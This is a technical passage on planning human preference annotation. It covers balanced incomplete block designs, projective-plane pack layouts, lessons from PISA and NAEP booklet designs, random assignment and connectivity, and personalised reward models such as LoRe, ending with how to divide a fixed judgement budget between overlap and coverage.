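| Ana | R1 | R2 | R4 |
| Ben | R2 | R3 | R5 |
| Cleo | R3 | R4 | R6 |
| Dev | R4 | R5 | R7 |
| Eli | R5 | R6 | R1 |
| Fay | R6 | R7 | R2 |
| Gus | R7 | R1 | R3 |

Each list adds one to every number in the list above it, with R1 following R7. So v = b = 7, r = k = 3 and λ = 1. For instance, R1 and R2 appear together only on Ana's list.

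Any two annotators also share exactly one item. Ana judges three items, and each has two other judges. These six judges must all be different people, because if someone shared two items with Ana, two people would judge the same pair of items, and λ = 1 allows only one. There are only six other annotators, so Ana shares exactly one item with each. In general, any two annotators share exactly λ items when b = v, but not when there are more annotators than items.

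### What the efficiency factor measures

If three annotators had instead judged all seven items, they would also have made 21 judgements, three per item. Each person's severity would have affected every item equally, so it would have cancelled out of any comparison between items. With a noise variance of 1, the estimated difference between two items would have had a variance of 2/3.

In the seven-annotator design, Ana's severity affects only R1, R2 and R4. The team has to estimate it from the same few ratings, which raises the variance to 6/7. The efficiency factor is the ratio of the two variances:

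(2/3) / (6/7) = 7/9 = 0.78

The efficiency factor of any balanced design is λv/(rk). A factor of 0.78 means that standard errors are about 13% larger than if each annotator judged every item, with the same number of judges per item.

This holds under the severity model if everyone finishes their list and ratings are equally noisy in both plans. Assuming equal noise may underestimate short lists, because people who judge three things may well be more careful than people who judge seven. The textbook chapter *Incomplete-Block Designs* calculates that, in the example with seven items, short lists give better comparisons if their noise variance is less than 7/9 of that of long lists.

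If a balanced design exists for given values of v, b and k, it is the best plan with those values. Bailey and Cameron cite proofs that it minimises the average variance of the comparisons, their joint uncertainty and the variance of the least precise comparison. But an unbalanced plan with more annotators can beat a balanced plan with fewer.

### Fifty-seven packs of ten items

The team in the running example can't balance single items. If each person judges 80 of the 570 items, the two equations have no solution with fewer than 32,433 annotators. The team can instead group the items into packs and balance the packs.

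With 57 annotators, a design called the projective plane of order 7 fits exactly. The name comes from geometry. Any two points of the plane lie on exactly one line, and any two lines meet in exactly one point. If packs are points and annotators are lines, this means that any two packs have one annotator in common and any two annotators have one pack in common. A plane of order q has q² + q + 1 points with q + 1 on each line, and mathematicians know how to construct one whenever q is a prime number or a power of one. For q = 7 this gives

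v = b = 57, r = k = 8, λ = 1

If each pack holds ten items, the dataset has 570 items, each with eight judges. Each annotator makes 80 judgements and shares exactly ten items with each of the other 56. The plan uses 4,560 judgements in total, 14% of the 32,490 needed for all 57 people to judge every item. Its efficiency factor is 57/64, or about 0.89.

The layout needs no special software. Number the packs and the lists from 0 to 56, and put these packs on list 0:

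0, 1, 3, 13, 32, 36, 43, 52

Adding 1 to every number in a list, with 56 going back to 0, gives the next list. List 1 is 1, 2, 4, 14, 33, 37, 44, 53, which shares only pack 1 with list 0. The layout is balanced because the 56 differences between these eight numbers, counted with the same wraparound, include each number from 1 to 56 exactly once. Mathematicians call such a starting list a difference set.

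The next table compares the plan with two earlier ones that use the same budget. The errors assume one-point noise, as before.

| Plan | Items | Judges per item | Items that two annotators share | Error in a severity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten anchors | 4,000 | 57 for anchors, 1 for the rest | 10 | 0.45 |
| Mixed | 2,280 | 2 | 1 or 2 | 0.22 |
| Balanced packs | 570 | 8 | 10 | 0.17 |

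Two annotators share ten items under both the anchor plan and the pack plan, but the pack plan's error is less than half as large. Under the anchor plan, only those ten items connect Ana and Ben. Under the pack plan, they also each share ten items with each of the other 55 annotators, and most of the information about Ana and Ben's relative severity comes through those annotators.

A badly chosen pack also does less harm than a badly chosen set of anchors, because each pack directly links only 28 of the 1,596 pairs of annotators. Every item has eight judges, so the team can use all 4,560 judgements to study how tastes differ, instead of only the 570 made on anchors. The drawback is that the design covers only 570 items, down from 4,000.

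The factor of 0.89 compares the plan's precision with that of a plan in which eight people judge all 570 items, not one in which everyone judges everything. It applies to comparisons between annotators and between the averages of whole packs, but not between single items. Two items in the same pack have the same eight judges, so severity cancels out and no precision is lost. For two items in different packs, the factor is 0.99, because 80 judgements per person are enough to estimate severity quite well.

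### Building the assignment

The team first sets the pack size, which has to be ten judgements if each person makes 80 judgements across eight packs. Other planes suit teams of other sizes: 31 annotators can take six packs each, 73 can take nine, and 91 can take ten.

When filling the packs, a team collecting ratings should put all the responses to a prompt in the same pack, so that the same people rate them. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) tested this on translation systems. When one rater judged every system's output for the same input, repeated studies ranked the systems far more consistently than without this grouping, and stability roughly doubled for English–German translation. A pack of ten could hold two responses to each of five prompts. The prompts should cover different topics, because if all ten items were medical, the 28 pairs of annotators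 who share the pack could be compared directly only on medicine.

In the same paper, equal workloads gave more stable rankings for English–German translation, but very unequal workloads did for English–Chinese. A team that wants to compare annotators should still keep workloads equal, because unequal workloads can leave some people with too few judgements to estimate their preferences precisely.

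The team then randomly assigns numbers to packs and lists to people. It should also decide the order in which people see their packs, since fatigue can change their answers. Frey, Hartig and Rupp (2009) report in *An NCME Instructional Module on Booklet Designs in Large-Scale Assessments* that, in an international school test in 2003, about 10% more students answered a question of average difficulty correctly when it came in the first part of the test than when it came in the last.

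In the layout above, each pack appears once in each of the eight positions across the lists. A balanced design with this property is called a Youden square, and the seven-item table is also one. The team can rearrange the eight positions, as long as it does so in the same way for everyone. Shuffling each person's packs separately, the textbook's method for ordinary block designs, would balance the positions only on average.

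If the annotators come from two countries, every pack should have judges from both. Survey organisers do this by "spiralling", which means handing out the lists in rotation and continuing the rotation from one classroom to the next. The team can redraw the lists if a pack ends up with seven judges from one country and one from the other.

### Forty years of school surveys

Large education surveys have used this approach since the 1980s. They have far more questions than one student could answer, so they group the questions into blocks and give each student a booklet with a few blocks. A block corresponds to a pack, and a booklet to an annotator's list.

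The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) runs one of these surveys, the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), in the United States. NCES's *Student Test Form and Booklet Block Design* explains that this lets the survey get precise results for every question while taking about an hour and a half of each student's time. Pairing the blocks also lets analysts calculate how students' results on one block correlate with their results on another. In annotation, this would mean learning whether people who favour short answers also favour formal ones.

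NCES's *Example of a BIB Design* has five blocks, A to E, and ten booklets with two blocks each. Every pair of blocks appears in one booklet, and every block comes first twice and second twice. However, a student with blocks A and B shares no questions with a student who has C and D. This doesn't matter much to NAEP, which gives each booklet to a large group of students and compares groups, but it would matter to a team with one annotator per list.

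The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds around the world, is closer to the running example. In 2006 it had 13 clusters of questions, with four in each booklet. According to Frey and colleagues, the booklets formed a Youden square, which for these numbers is the projective plane of order 3. The design needed 13 booklets, while using every possible selection and order of four clusters would have taken 17,160.

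PISA has since begun choosing some questions according to how well a student did on earlier ones, and by 2025 it did so in science, reading and mathematics, according to the Scottish Government's *Programme for International Student Assessment 2025*. It still assigns some questions at random. The OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) says that a quarter of students took a fixed set of mathematics questions, so that every question would have answers from students of widely differing ability. An annotation team that chose later items to suit each person's apparent tastes would need a similar safeguard to learn what people with other tastes think of those items.

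These surveys show that balanced designs work on a huge scale, but their goal is easier than measuring individuals. PISA describes populations, and the Scottish Government stresses that it isn't meant to give scores to individual pupils. Frey and colleagues accept moderate precision for each student as long as group averages are precise. The surveys are therefore good evidence that the method gives fair comparisons between items and between large groups, but much weaker evidence that it can place individuals such as Ana and Ben.

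### When no exact design fits

A team of 114 can use two copies of the 57 lists. Both r and λ double, and the efficiency factor stays at 0.89. A team of 60 can hand out three of the lists twice, which upsets the balance only slightly.

Another option is to balance only the pairs that matter. NCES's *Example of a Partially Balanced Incomplete Block (pBIB) Design* has four blocks from each of two subject areas. Twelve booklets cover every pair of blocks within the same area, and four more pair each block with one block from the other area. A team could do the same with prompts about medicine and law if it cared mostly about comparisons within each field.

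Software can also search for a plan. Van der Linden and Carlson, in *Calculating balanced incomplete block design for educational assessment*, use 0-1 linear programming, which represents each possible placement as a yes-or-no decision and the requirements as linear equations and inequalities. Practical limits, such as a maximum list length, are added as extra inequalities.

When each item has only two judges, a simpler method is to list every pair of annotators and assign items to the pairs in turn. Uto used this method in the linking simulations and extended it to larger groups of raters. For 57 annotators and 2,280 items, it produces the mixed plan. With eight judges per item, there are 1.65 billion possible groups, so a team would have to choose groups carefully instead of working down the list.

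Niu and Rosenberger built the lists of posters for their competition one judge at a time. Each early judge's list has one poster from a previous judge's list and four of the posters with the fewest reviews. Handing out the lists in the order they were built keeps the graph connected no matter how many judges turn up.

Their simulation also measured how much near-balance helps, using 200 posters, 100 judges with five posters each, and 30 prizes. Under every plan, typically only 18 of the 30 best posters won. Near-balance raised that number by about 0.75 compared with a simple random assignment, and also balancing the pairs of posters added nothing measurable. However, the random assignment split the graph in 27 of 1,000 runs. The simulation tested only how well the plans identify the best posters, so it provides little evidence about comparing the judges.

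A rating plan can have the right totals and still connect the raters poorly. *Development of a Software Prototype for Generating and Classifying Incomplete Many-Facet-Rasch Model* (McEwen, 2015) describes a program that generates rating plans for eight raters and 24 objects, with two, four or six raters per object. Plans with identical totals varied greatly in how well they connected the raters. McEwen recommends drawing the network of any proposed plan before collecting ratings.

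Three plans of this size show how much the errors can vary. Each plan has two raters per object and six objects per rater. The errors come from the circuit calculation with one-point noise.

| Plan | Smallest error between two raters | Largest error between two raters |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate pairs, six shared objects each | 0.58 | no comparison possible |
| A ring, three shared objects per neighbour | 0.76 | 1.15 |
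| One shared object for 24 of the 28 pairs | 0.76 | 0.82 |

Comparisons across a ring become much less precise as the ring grows. In *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 raters each heard four pieces of music and shared two with the rater before and two with the rater after. This connects all the raters, but if each rated each piece once, the error in comparing raters on opposite sides of the ring would be about five times the noise in a single rating.

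The type of plan also affects how well researchers can detect raters' habits. In *The Effects of Incomplete Rating Designs in Combination With Rater Effects*, Wind and Jones (2019) used simulations to look for raters who were too harsh, were too lenient or overused the middle of the scale. They could detect all three habits under three types of incomplete plan, including one with anchors, but their statistics were more sensitive under some plans than others.

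### Where the balance breaks down

Some annotators will drop out. If Ana never starts, the other 56 annotators still share exactly ten items with each other, and her eight packs each lose only one judge. If she stops after four packs, she shares ten items with 28 people and none with the other 28. She is still connected to those 28 through other annotators, but the team can't directly check whether she agrees with them. Rotating the order of the packs helps because people tend to abandon the end of a list, and each pack comes last on only one annotator's list.

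Packs also keep each item with the same neighbours. A mediocre response may look good beside nine terrible ones, and all eight of its judges see it with those same nine. If this adds half a point to their ratings, neither averaging over the judges nor rotating whole packs will remove it. Shuffling the items inside each pack separately for every annotator does prevent one response from always coming straight after another. A team that runs two copies of the design can also sort the items into new packs for the second copy.

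New items rarely fit into a balanced design. With eight packs per person, exact balance over 58 packs instead of 57 would take at least 1,653 annotators. The team could add one item to every pack, which makes room for 57 new items but gives each person eight more judgements. It could also accept some imbalance, but Frey and colleagues warn that small changes to a finished design can cause large statistical problems, so the team should test the altered plan again. Prompts that annotators write during a live conversation can't go into such a design because nobody knows them in advance.

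A design that balances comparisons of averages may still collect too few ratings to fit a map of tastes. The seven-annotator example compares every pair of annotators' severity equally well, but it has only 21 ratings, and a rank-2 map of seven people and seven items has 2 × (7 + 7 − 2) = 24 unknowns.

Packs can hide this problem. Suppose ten annotators use NCES's ten booklets, with ten items in each of the five blocks. They make 200 judgements, and a map of rank 3 has 3 × (10 + 50 − 3) = 171 unknowns, so the plan seems to have more than enough ratings. But each block has only four judges. By the earlier formula, fixing the relative positions of four people at rank 3 takes 3 × (4 − 3) = 3 constraints, so each block can supply at most three. The five blocks therefore supply at most 15, while placing all ten annotators takes 3 × (10 − 3) = 21. Adding items to the blocks would not help, because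 the same four people would judge every added item. The 57-pack layout, with eight judges per pack, has enough constraints by this count up to rank 7, but the team should still run the random-point test at the rank it plans to use.

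## Sampling items at random, and linking through text features

Dropouts, latecomers and new items all upset a balanced design. A simpler plan is to let each annotator draw items at random from a common pool, which needs no special layout and works with any number of people and items. If Ana quits halfway, the items she has judged are still a random sample of the pool, as long as she didn't quit because of what she was reading. Someone who joins late draws a random list from the same pool.

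Random draws also let the team generalise to the whole pool. If Ana picks the more formal response in 60 of 80 randomly drawn pairs, the team can estimate that she would do so in 75% of the whole pool, with a standard error of about 5 points. From ten hand-picked anchors, the team would learn only how she judges those ten.

### Drawing 8 of the 57 packs

Take the 57 packs of ten items from the balanced plan, but let each of the 57 annotators draw eight packs at random. Ben shares nothing with Ana if all his packs come from the 49 that she didn't draw. The chance of this is

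(49/57) × (48/56) × … × (42/50) = 0.27

so about 27% of the pairs of annotators share no items. Another 42% share one pack, 24% share two and 7% share more. In the balanced plan, every pair shares exactly one.

The missing overlap hardly affects the severity estimates, because many indirect routes connect any two people. The error in a severity difference, by the circuit calculation, is about 0.17 points for nearly every pair, as in the balanced plan, even when the two people have no packs in common. But the team can't directly check whether those two people agree. The number of judges per pack also varies. It averages eight, but typically two of the 57 packs have three or fewer.

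A random plan could split the graph into separate pieces. The theory of when this happens comes partly from research on wireless networks. *Zero-one laws for connectivity in random key graphs* (Yağan and Makowski, 2009) studies n sensors that each hold K cryptographic keys, drawn at random from a pool of P. Two sensors can communicate securely if they share a key. The random plan has the same structure, with annotators in place of sensors and packs in place of keys.

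The result depends on K²/P, the average number of packs that two people share. As n grows, the graph is almost certain to be connected if n × K²/P exceeds log n by an ever larger margin, and almost certain to be split if it falls short by an ever larger margin. The proof requires at least two packs per person and a pool that grows at least in proportion to the number of people. In the example, K²/P is 64/57 = 1.12, well above the threshold of (log 57)/57 = 0.07, and the chance of a split is far below one in a trillion.

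Near the threshold, a plan usually fails because one person shares nothing with anyone else. If each annotator drew only two packs, the plan would be almost exactly at the threshold and leave somebody out more often than not. With three packs, it would connect everyone more than 99% of the time. The team therefore has plenty of room for people stopping early. Even if all 57 people stopped after four packs, the chance of anyone being cut off would be about three in a million.

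A stricter requirement is that the graph stay connected after any k − 1 annotators leave. *k-Connectivity in Random Key Graphs with Unreliable Links* (2012) cites a classic result that, when each link appears independently, this requirement raises the threshold for the link probability only from (log n)/n to (log n + (k − 1) log log n)/n. For 57 people and k = 3, it rises from 0.07 to 0.12.

### Drawing 80 of 4,000 items

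Now suppose each annotator draws 80 single items from a pool of 4,000. Two annotators share 80 × 80/4,000 = 1.6 items on average. The graph is again almost certainly connected, but the judgements are spread very thinly:

| Judges | Share of items | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 1,265 |
| 1 | 37% | 1,471 |
| 2 | 21% | 841 |
| 3 | 8% | 315 |
| 4 or more | 3% | 109 |

With independent draws, nearly a third of the pool goes unjudged. The team could avoid this by shuffling the items and dealing them out in rotation, so that 3,440 items have one judge and 560 have two. But this would give only 560 cases of two people judging the same item, compared with about 2,550 under independent draws. When there is barely more than one judgement per item on average, most of the overlap comes from judgements being spread unevenly across items.

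At rank 3, only items with at least four judges provide information about the annotators. As counted earlier, an item with j judges supplies j − 3 constraints, so the 109 such items supply about 137. Fixing the relative positions of 57 people takes 3 × 54 = 162 constraints, so a typical draw can't support a rank 3 map even if the ratings contain no noise. At rank 2, the same draw supplies about 560 constraints, and the map needs only 110. If the team wants rank 3, it could draw from 2,000 items instead, which would supply about 610 constraints.

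| Plan | Items judged | Items that two annotators share, on average | Pairs of annotators that share none | Error in a severity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced packs | 570 | 10 | 0% | 0.17 |
| Random packs | about 570 | 11.2 | 27% | 0.17 |
| Random items from 4,000 | about 2,735 | 1.6 | 20% | 0.25 |

The errors in the table are calculated from shared items only and again assume one-point noise. Random draws provide more information, because everyone's items come from the same pool and should be about equally good on average. If quality varies across the pool with a standard deviation of one point, subtracting Ana's average rating from Ben's estimates their difference in severity with an error of 0.22. A model that treats the items as a random sample can use both kinds of information, which reduces the error from 0.25 to about 0.20.

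### What matrix-completion theory guarantees

Pimentel-Alarcón and colleagues also prove a guarantee for random draws. In the version for this problem, each item independently draws its judges from d annotators, with every annotator equally likely. The rank r must be at most d/6. Let ε be the acceptable chance of failure. If every item has at least 2r judges, and also at least

12 × (log(d/ε) + 1)

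judges, then with probability at least 1 − ε the plan is finitely completable, given r(d − r) items. With (r + 1)(d − r) items it is uniquely completable. For short, the number of judges per item must be of the order of max(r, log d). The logarithm reflects the risk of leaving someone out, because when there are about as many items as annotators and each item has only a few judges, some annotator will probably get no items at all.

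The guarantee isn't useful for a team of 57, because a 5% chance of failure would require 97 judges per item. Swapping the roles of annotators and items doesn't help, because with 570 items and rank 3, it would require at least 1,701 people making 125 judgements each.

The formula is more useful for showing how slowly the requirement grows as annotators are added. With 1,000 annotators, 131 judges per item are enough, and with 10,000 annotators, 159 are enough. Much sparser plans often work too, so the team can draw an assignment, run the random-point test described earlier, and draw again if it fails.

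The guarantee also assumes that the ratings contain no noise. *On Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Robust Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (Ashraphijuo, Aggarwal and Wang, 2017) extends it to tables in which a few ratings per item are wrong and the rest are exact. By its formula, with 600 annotators and a 1% chance of failure, allowing one wrong rating per item raises the requirement from about 145 judges to about 275. This may suit occasional misclicks, but ordinary inconsistency affects every rating a little.

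### Assigning people to batches at random

A team can randomise people instead of items. For example, it can toss a coin to decide which of two fixed batches of items each annotator will judge. Testing specialists call this the random groups design. The team can then compare group averages without anchors, as with the randomly formed groups of exam candidates.

It works better with larger groups. If severity varies between people with a standard deviation of one point, the average severities of groups of 28 and 29 people will differ by chance with a standard deviation of 0.26 points. For two groups of 1,000, this falls to 0.04.

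However, the coin toss doesn't place individuals on the scale. If Ana and Ben are in different groups, the team can use the items each group shares to work out how severe each of them is compared with the rest of their own group. Comparing Ana with Ben then adds the chance difference of 0.26 between the groups, which more judgements would not reduce.

### When annotators choose their own prompts

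When people write their own prompts, what they ask depends on who they are, so the prompts are not a random sample from a common pool. If Ana asks harder questions than Ben and gets answers that are one point worse, her average rating will be one point lower for this reason alone, whether she rates 80 answers or 8,000.

A team that wants realistic prompts can still assign items at random if it collects the data in two stages. First, the annotators write their prompts, and the team generates a fixed set of responses. Then the team pools all the items and gives each annotator a random sample to judge. The drawback is that people mostly judge answers to questions they did not ask and may care less about.

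### From collaborative ranking to reward models

A chatbot can write endless responses, and any pool contains only a tiny fraction of them. Even if researchers mapped the pool perfectly, they would know nothing about a new response until several people had judged it. This is why many researchers try to link people through features of the text instead of shared items.

The idea comes from collaborative ranking, which recommender systems use to predict, for example, which films a person will like. The method is the map of tastes again, with choices in place of ratings. If the table P of everyone's utilities has rank r, it is the product

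P = W × R

where W holds the users' weights and R holds the items' features. The algorithm estimates both from everyone's choices.

Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, gave the first theoretical analysis of such a method. With n comparisons, the squared error shrinks in proportion to (r × d × log d)/n, where d is the average of the number of users and the number of items. The number of comparisons needed is therefore the same as the number of ratings needed, up to a constant factor. The theory has to limit how large any one utility can be, because if only Ana has strong feelings, and only about two items, random draws will almost certainly miss them.

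Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, express the requirement per person. Up to logarithmic factors, it is both necessary and sufficient for each user to make about

r × (1 + number of items/number of users)

comparisons, if no combination of user and item comes up much more often than the rest. For 57 people at rank 3, this gives 33 comparisons each for 570 responses, but 214 each for 4,000. With a budget of 80, the smaller pool may be feasible, but the larger one is not. Both theories allow any item to be compared with any other, whereas annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

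The requirement grows with the number of items because each item's features are unknown. If a language model could compute the features from the text, a new item would add no unknowns, and the team could place it on the map without anyone judging it first.

### LoRe step by step

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, do this by combining collaborative ranking with a reward model. The name is short for Low-Rank Reward Modeling. The version in their experiments works as follows:

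1. A pretrained reward model reads a prompt and a response and turns them into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. The model stays fixed.
2. A matrix A, the same for everyone, converts the embedding into a small number B of "basis rewards".
3. Each user has B weights, none of them negative, which add up to one. The user's reward for a response is the weighted average of its basis rewards.
4. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two rewards into the chance of each choice. The algorithm adjusts A and all the users' weights together to fit everyone's choices.
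5. For a new user, A stays fixed and the algorithm estimates only the B weights, from a handful of choices.

Suppose there are two basis rewards, which happen to reflect brevity and formality. Response A scores 3 and 0, and response B scores 1 and 4. If Ana's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, her rewards are 2.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so she should choose A 69% of the time. If Ben's weights are 0.3 and 0.7, his rewards are 0.9 and 3.1, so he should choose A 10% of the time. The model can make these predictions even if neither has seen A or B and they have never judged the same item, because the shared matrix links them.

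Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, group LoRe with PAL, VPL and PReF, which also place each user in a small space of preferences and need labelled choices to do so. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, adjust the reward model itself for each user, with part of each adjustment shared across users. On Reddit summaries, this raised the accuracy of predicted choices from 73.25% for the best earlier method to 74.65% with one language model, and from 66.13% to 66.93% with another.

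None of these methods settles whether one person's unit of preference equals another's. LoRe makes everyone's weights add up to one, but this sets the units only by convention. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related limit. If a model estimates both the average and the spread of a response's reward, multiplying both by the same positive number leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Absolute judgements against two fixed thresholds remove this ambiguity. The paper calls these thresholds anchors, but they are not shared items.

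### What user diversity can and cannot do

Learning the shared features requires people with different tastes. Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, works out how much their tastes must differ when each user's reward is a weighted sum of unknown shared features. The system repeatedly recommends responses to its users, observes their choices and updates its estimates. Its regret is the total reward users lose when it recommends something other than their favourite response.

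Kang's condition is that the users' weights must together cover every direction in which a change to the features could alter somebody's best response. Weights that vary independently along every feature satisfy it. But if everyone gave length exactly twice the weight of formality, their choices would reveal only that one combination of the two features. When the condition holds, the total regret of a simple learner that always acts on its current best estimate stays below a fixed limit, however long the learner runs. When the condition fails, the regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

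The proof supports recruiting people who disagree, and it does not require them to judge the same items. However, it assumes that the shared-feature model is true and that each user's favourite response beats all others by some minimum margin. Kang's simulations also generate their data from such a model. The proof therefore shows what features can achieve if they are right, but it gives no way to check whether they are, so it does not show that overlap is unnecessary.

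Diversity weakens the guarantee of Liu, Wang and colleagues when the shared structure is only approximate, because the guarantee includes an error term related to how much users' preferences differ.

Each person also has to make a minimum number of comparisons. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, study the ideal-point model when everyone shares a measure of distance that the researchers don't know. In a space of d dimensions, if each person makes d comparisons or fewer, the answers are compatible with every possible measure of distance, even with infinitely many people. Each new person adds d unknowns, because their ideal point has d coordinates.

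The result holds for almost every set of items, and 80 comparisons are far fewer than 4,096 dimensions. An exception is when the items fall into groups that each vary in only a few ways. Researchers can then learn the measure of distance within each group and combine these measures. LoRe instead avoids the problem by assuming that a few weights describe each person. If that assumption is wrong, its comparisons between people may be wrong too.

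### Features can repeat the original confusion

Suppose again that Ana picks the longer response in 60 of her 80 pairs and Ben does so in 30 of a different 80. If length is the model's only feature, Ana's weight on length is 1.1 and Ben's is −0.5. But the longer responses in Ana's pairs may also have been more accurate, and the model has no feature for accuracy. Her weight on length would then include her preference for accuracy, so annotator and item would again be confounded.

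A feature can also mean different things in different places. *PRISM-X* (2026) mentions an analysis of preference datasets in which Reddit users prefer informality and PRISM participants dislike it. The two groups may have opposite tastes, or the difference may come from the setting, since one person might well enjoy an informal comment on Reddit and dislike an informal answer from a chatbot.

Even the direction that represents a feature inside a reward model may be unstable. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found directions for six concepts by having a language model write pairs of responses that differed in just one concept. They then repeated this with a different language model and identical instructions, and compared the two sets of directions by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated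 ones and −1 for opposites. The cosine averaged 0.67 across the six concepts and was −0.25 for the concept of repetition, although both models' examples looked correct. Random error doesn't explain this, because directions from two halves of the same model's examples had a cosine of about 0.95.

### Tests on real annotators

In early results on PRISM, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of choices correctly, both for people in the training data and for new people. A single reward model for everyone had an accuracy of 64% for the first group and 61% for the second. LoRe's accuracy was surprising because the researchers had fewer than four training examples per person.

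Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in LoRe's released code. The code stored the chosen response as ordinary text but the rejected one as a list, which reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model could therefore identify the preferred response from the punctuation alone. When they fixed the bug, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. LoRe's developers confirmed in correspondence that the bug had affected their published numbers.

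Eldagla and colleagues then built their own version, which splits each person's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal part. On Community Alignment, with 200 people and a median of 225 choices each, this model was about three percentage points more accurate than the pretrained one. The entire gain came from the common part, since setting all the personal parts to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. The personal parts didn't help on PRISM either. For new users, estimating a personal part from five choices made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the common part alone.

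This could mean the method can't detect personal tastes, so they tested it on 60 artificial users with known tastes. For these users, a user's own weights were about 40 points more accurate than another user's. They also planted two opposite tastes in the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%. But the planted preference was large, about half the size of a typical difference between two embeddings, so the method could still miss subtler tastes. It also matched only about half of the artificial users to their own tastes.

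The tests therefore don't show that real people have the same tastes. The embedding could also explain the results. It comes from a reward model trained to predict a single score, so it may have discarded much of what distinguishes one person from another.

### Shared items as a check on the features

The artificial users show why shared items are still necessary. Eldagla and colleagues point out that if they had written separate responses for each user, no two users would have judged the same item. If each user preferred the response written for them, one common score could have reached high accuracy by learning to recognise tailored responses. This would have looked like successful personalisation, even though no personal weights were needed. They therefore had all users judge the same pool, in which 37% of the response pairs had at least one user preferring each response. A single common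 score was right only 52% of the time, while each user's own weights were right 91% of the time.

A team with real annotators can run a similar check by estimating each person's weights from the items that only they judged, then using those weights to predict who will disagree on the shared items. Everyone sees the same text on the shared items, so any quality that the features miss is the same for every annotator. If Ana and Ben choose the longer response equally often on shared pairs, the gap of 1.6 between their weights probably came from differences in the items they judged alone.

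For two people, the check needs a fair number of pairs. With 20 shared pairs and nearly even choices, the difference between Ana's and Ben's weights on length has a standard error of about 0.6. If their private items showed a gap of 1.6 and the shared pairs showed none, the discrepancy would be a little over two standard errors, once the error in the private weights is included. The team can check the features much more reliably by comparing all 57 annotators' private weights with their choices on the shared pairs.

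Like anchors, the shared pairs should cover the topics and styles to which the team wants to apply the features.

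## Dividing a fixed budget between overlap and coverage

With a fixed budget, each repeat judgement of an item leaves one fewer judgement for new items. The best balance depends on what the team wants to estimate. Estimating an average over many people and prompts requires almost no overlap, while measuring disagreement on particular items requires a lot.

### Estimating an average preference

Suppose a team wants to know how strongly people prefer one chatbot to another on average. Each item is a prompt with one response from each chatbot, and annotators record their preference on a slider from −1 to +1. There are I items, A annotators with equal workloads, and K judgements per item. If the items and annotators are random samples, the variance of the average preference is

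item variance/I + annotator variance/A + residual variance/(I × K)

The item variance is how much the preference varies from prompt to prompt, and the annotator variance is how much people differ in their overall preference. The residual variance covers temporary noise and people's tastes for particular items.

Let the budget be 6,000 judgements from 300 annotators, and the variances 0.09, 0.04 and 0.25. One judgement per item gives 6,000 items and a variance of

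0.09/6,000 + 0.04/300 + 0.25/6,000 = 0.00019

so the standard error is 0.0138. Ten judgements per item give 600 items and a variance of

0.09/600 + 0.04/300 + 0.25/6,000 = 0.000325

which raises the standard error to 0.0180. Only the first term has changed. The last term depends on the total number of judgements, which the budget fixes, so overlap does nothing to reduce it. With ten judgements per item, the same 300 people would have to make about 20,300 judgements to bring the standard error back down to 0.0138.

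Adding annotators reduces the standard error more than collecting more judgements from the same annotators, because differences between annotators cause 70% of the variance when each item gets one judgement. Doubling the budget from 6,000 to 12,000 judgements with the same annotators reduces the standard error to 0.0127, but spreading the original 6,000 over 600 annotators reduces it to 0.0111.

Each new annotator also costs money to recruit and train. If this fixed cost equals the price of F judgements, the best workload per person, with one judgement per item, is

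√(F × (item variance + residual variance) / annotator variance)

For F = 20, this is √(20 × 0.34/0.04), or about 13 judgements. For the total cost of the 300-person plan, the team could hire 364 people for 13 judgements each, with a standard error of 0.0135, or 120 people for 80 each, with a standard error of 0.0192. The running example collects 80 judgements per person, far more than needed to estimate an average, to provide information about individuals.

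Overlap does not reduce precision in one case. If the team cares only about a fixed set of prompts and includes them all, the prompts are no longer a sample, so the item term disappears.

### Estimating disagreement

If only one person judges an item, we can't tell how much people disagree about it. For example, if only Ana judges a pair of responses and she picks the first, we don't know how many others would make the same choice.

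If ten people judge a pair of responses and split evenly, the share choosing the first response has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/10) = 0.16. The true share in the population could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Ten judgments are therefore enough to rule out near-unanimity, but not to distinguish an even split from a 65–35 one. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 100 people per item.

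Estimating average disagreement across a whole dataset takes far fewer judgements per item. Two are enough, because each item then supplies one pair of people who either agree or disagree. With 3,000 items judged twice, the estimated disagreement rate has a standard error of about 0.009, ignoring that the same people appear in many pairs.

### Studies that favour more items

Researchers who evaluate text-writing systems usually want to rank the systems by average quality, and their studies favour spreading judgements over many items. In *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, Steen and Markert (2021) collected ratings of five summaries of each of 100 news articles. Four of the summaries were written by different programs and one by a person. They divided the articles into 20 blocks of five and gave each block to three annotators, who judged all 25 summaries in it. This took 60 annotators and 1,500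 judgements per task.

Steen and Markert then drew smaller studies with equal budgets from these data. In some, each annotator had their own articles, and in others several annotators shared articles. Studies without sharing reproduced the full study's scores at least as well as those with sharing, and usually better. In simulations, they were also more likely to detect a real difference between the programs. This agrees with a 2017 theoretical result by Judd, Westfall and Kenny.

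The number of annotators mattered too. Steen and Markert simulated studies in which all the programs were equally good, and applied a standard test that should find a false difference 5% of the time. With only three annotators, each judging all 100 articles, the test found a false difference about 40% of the time. This happened because it treated every judgement as independent, so three people's tastes could appear to be a general preference.

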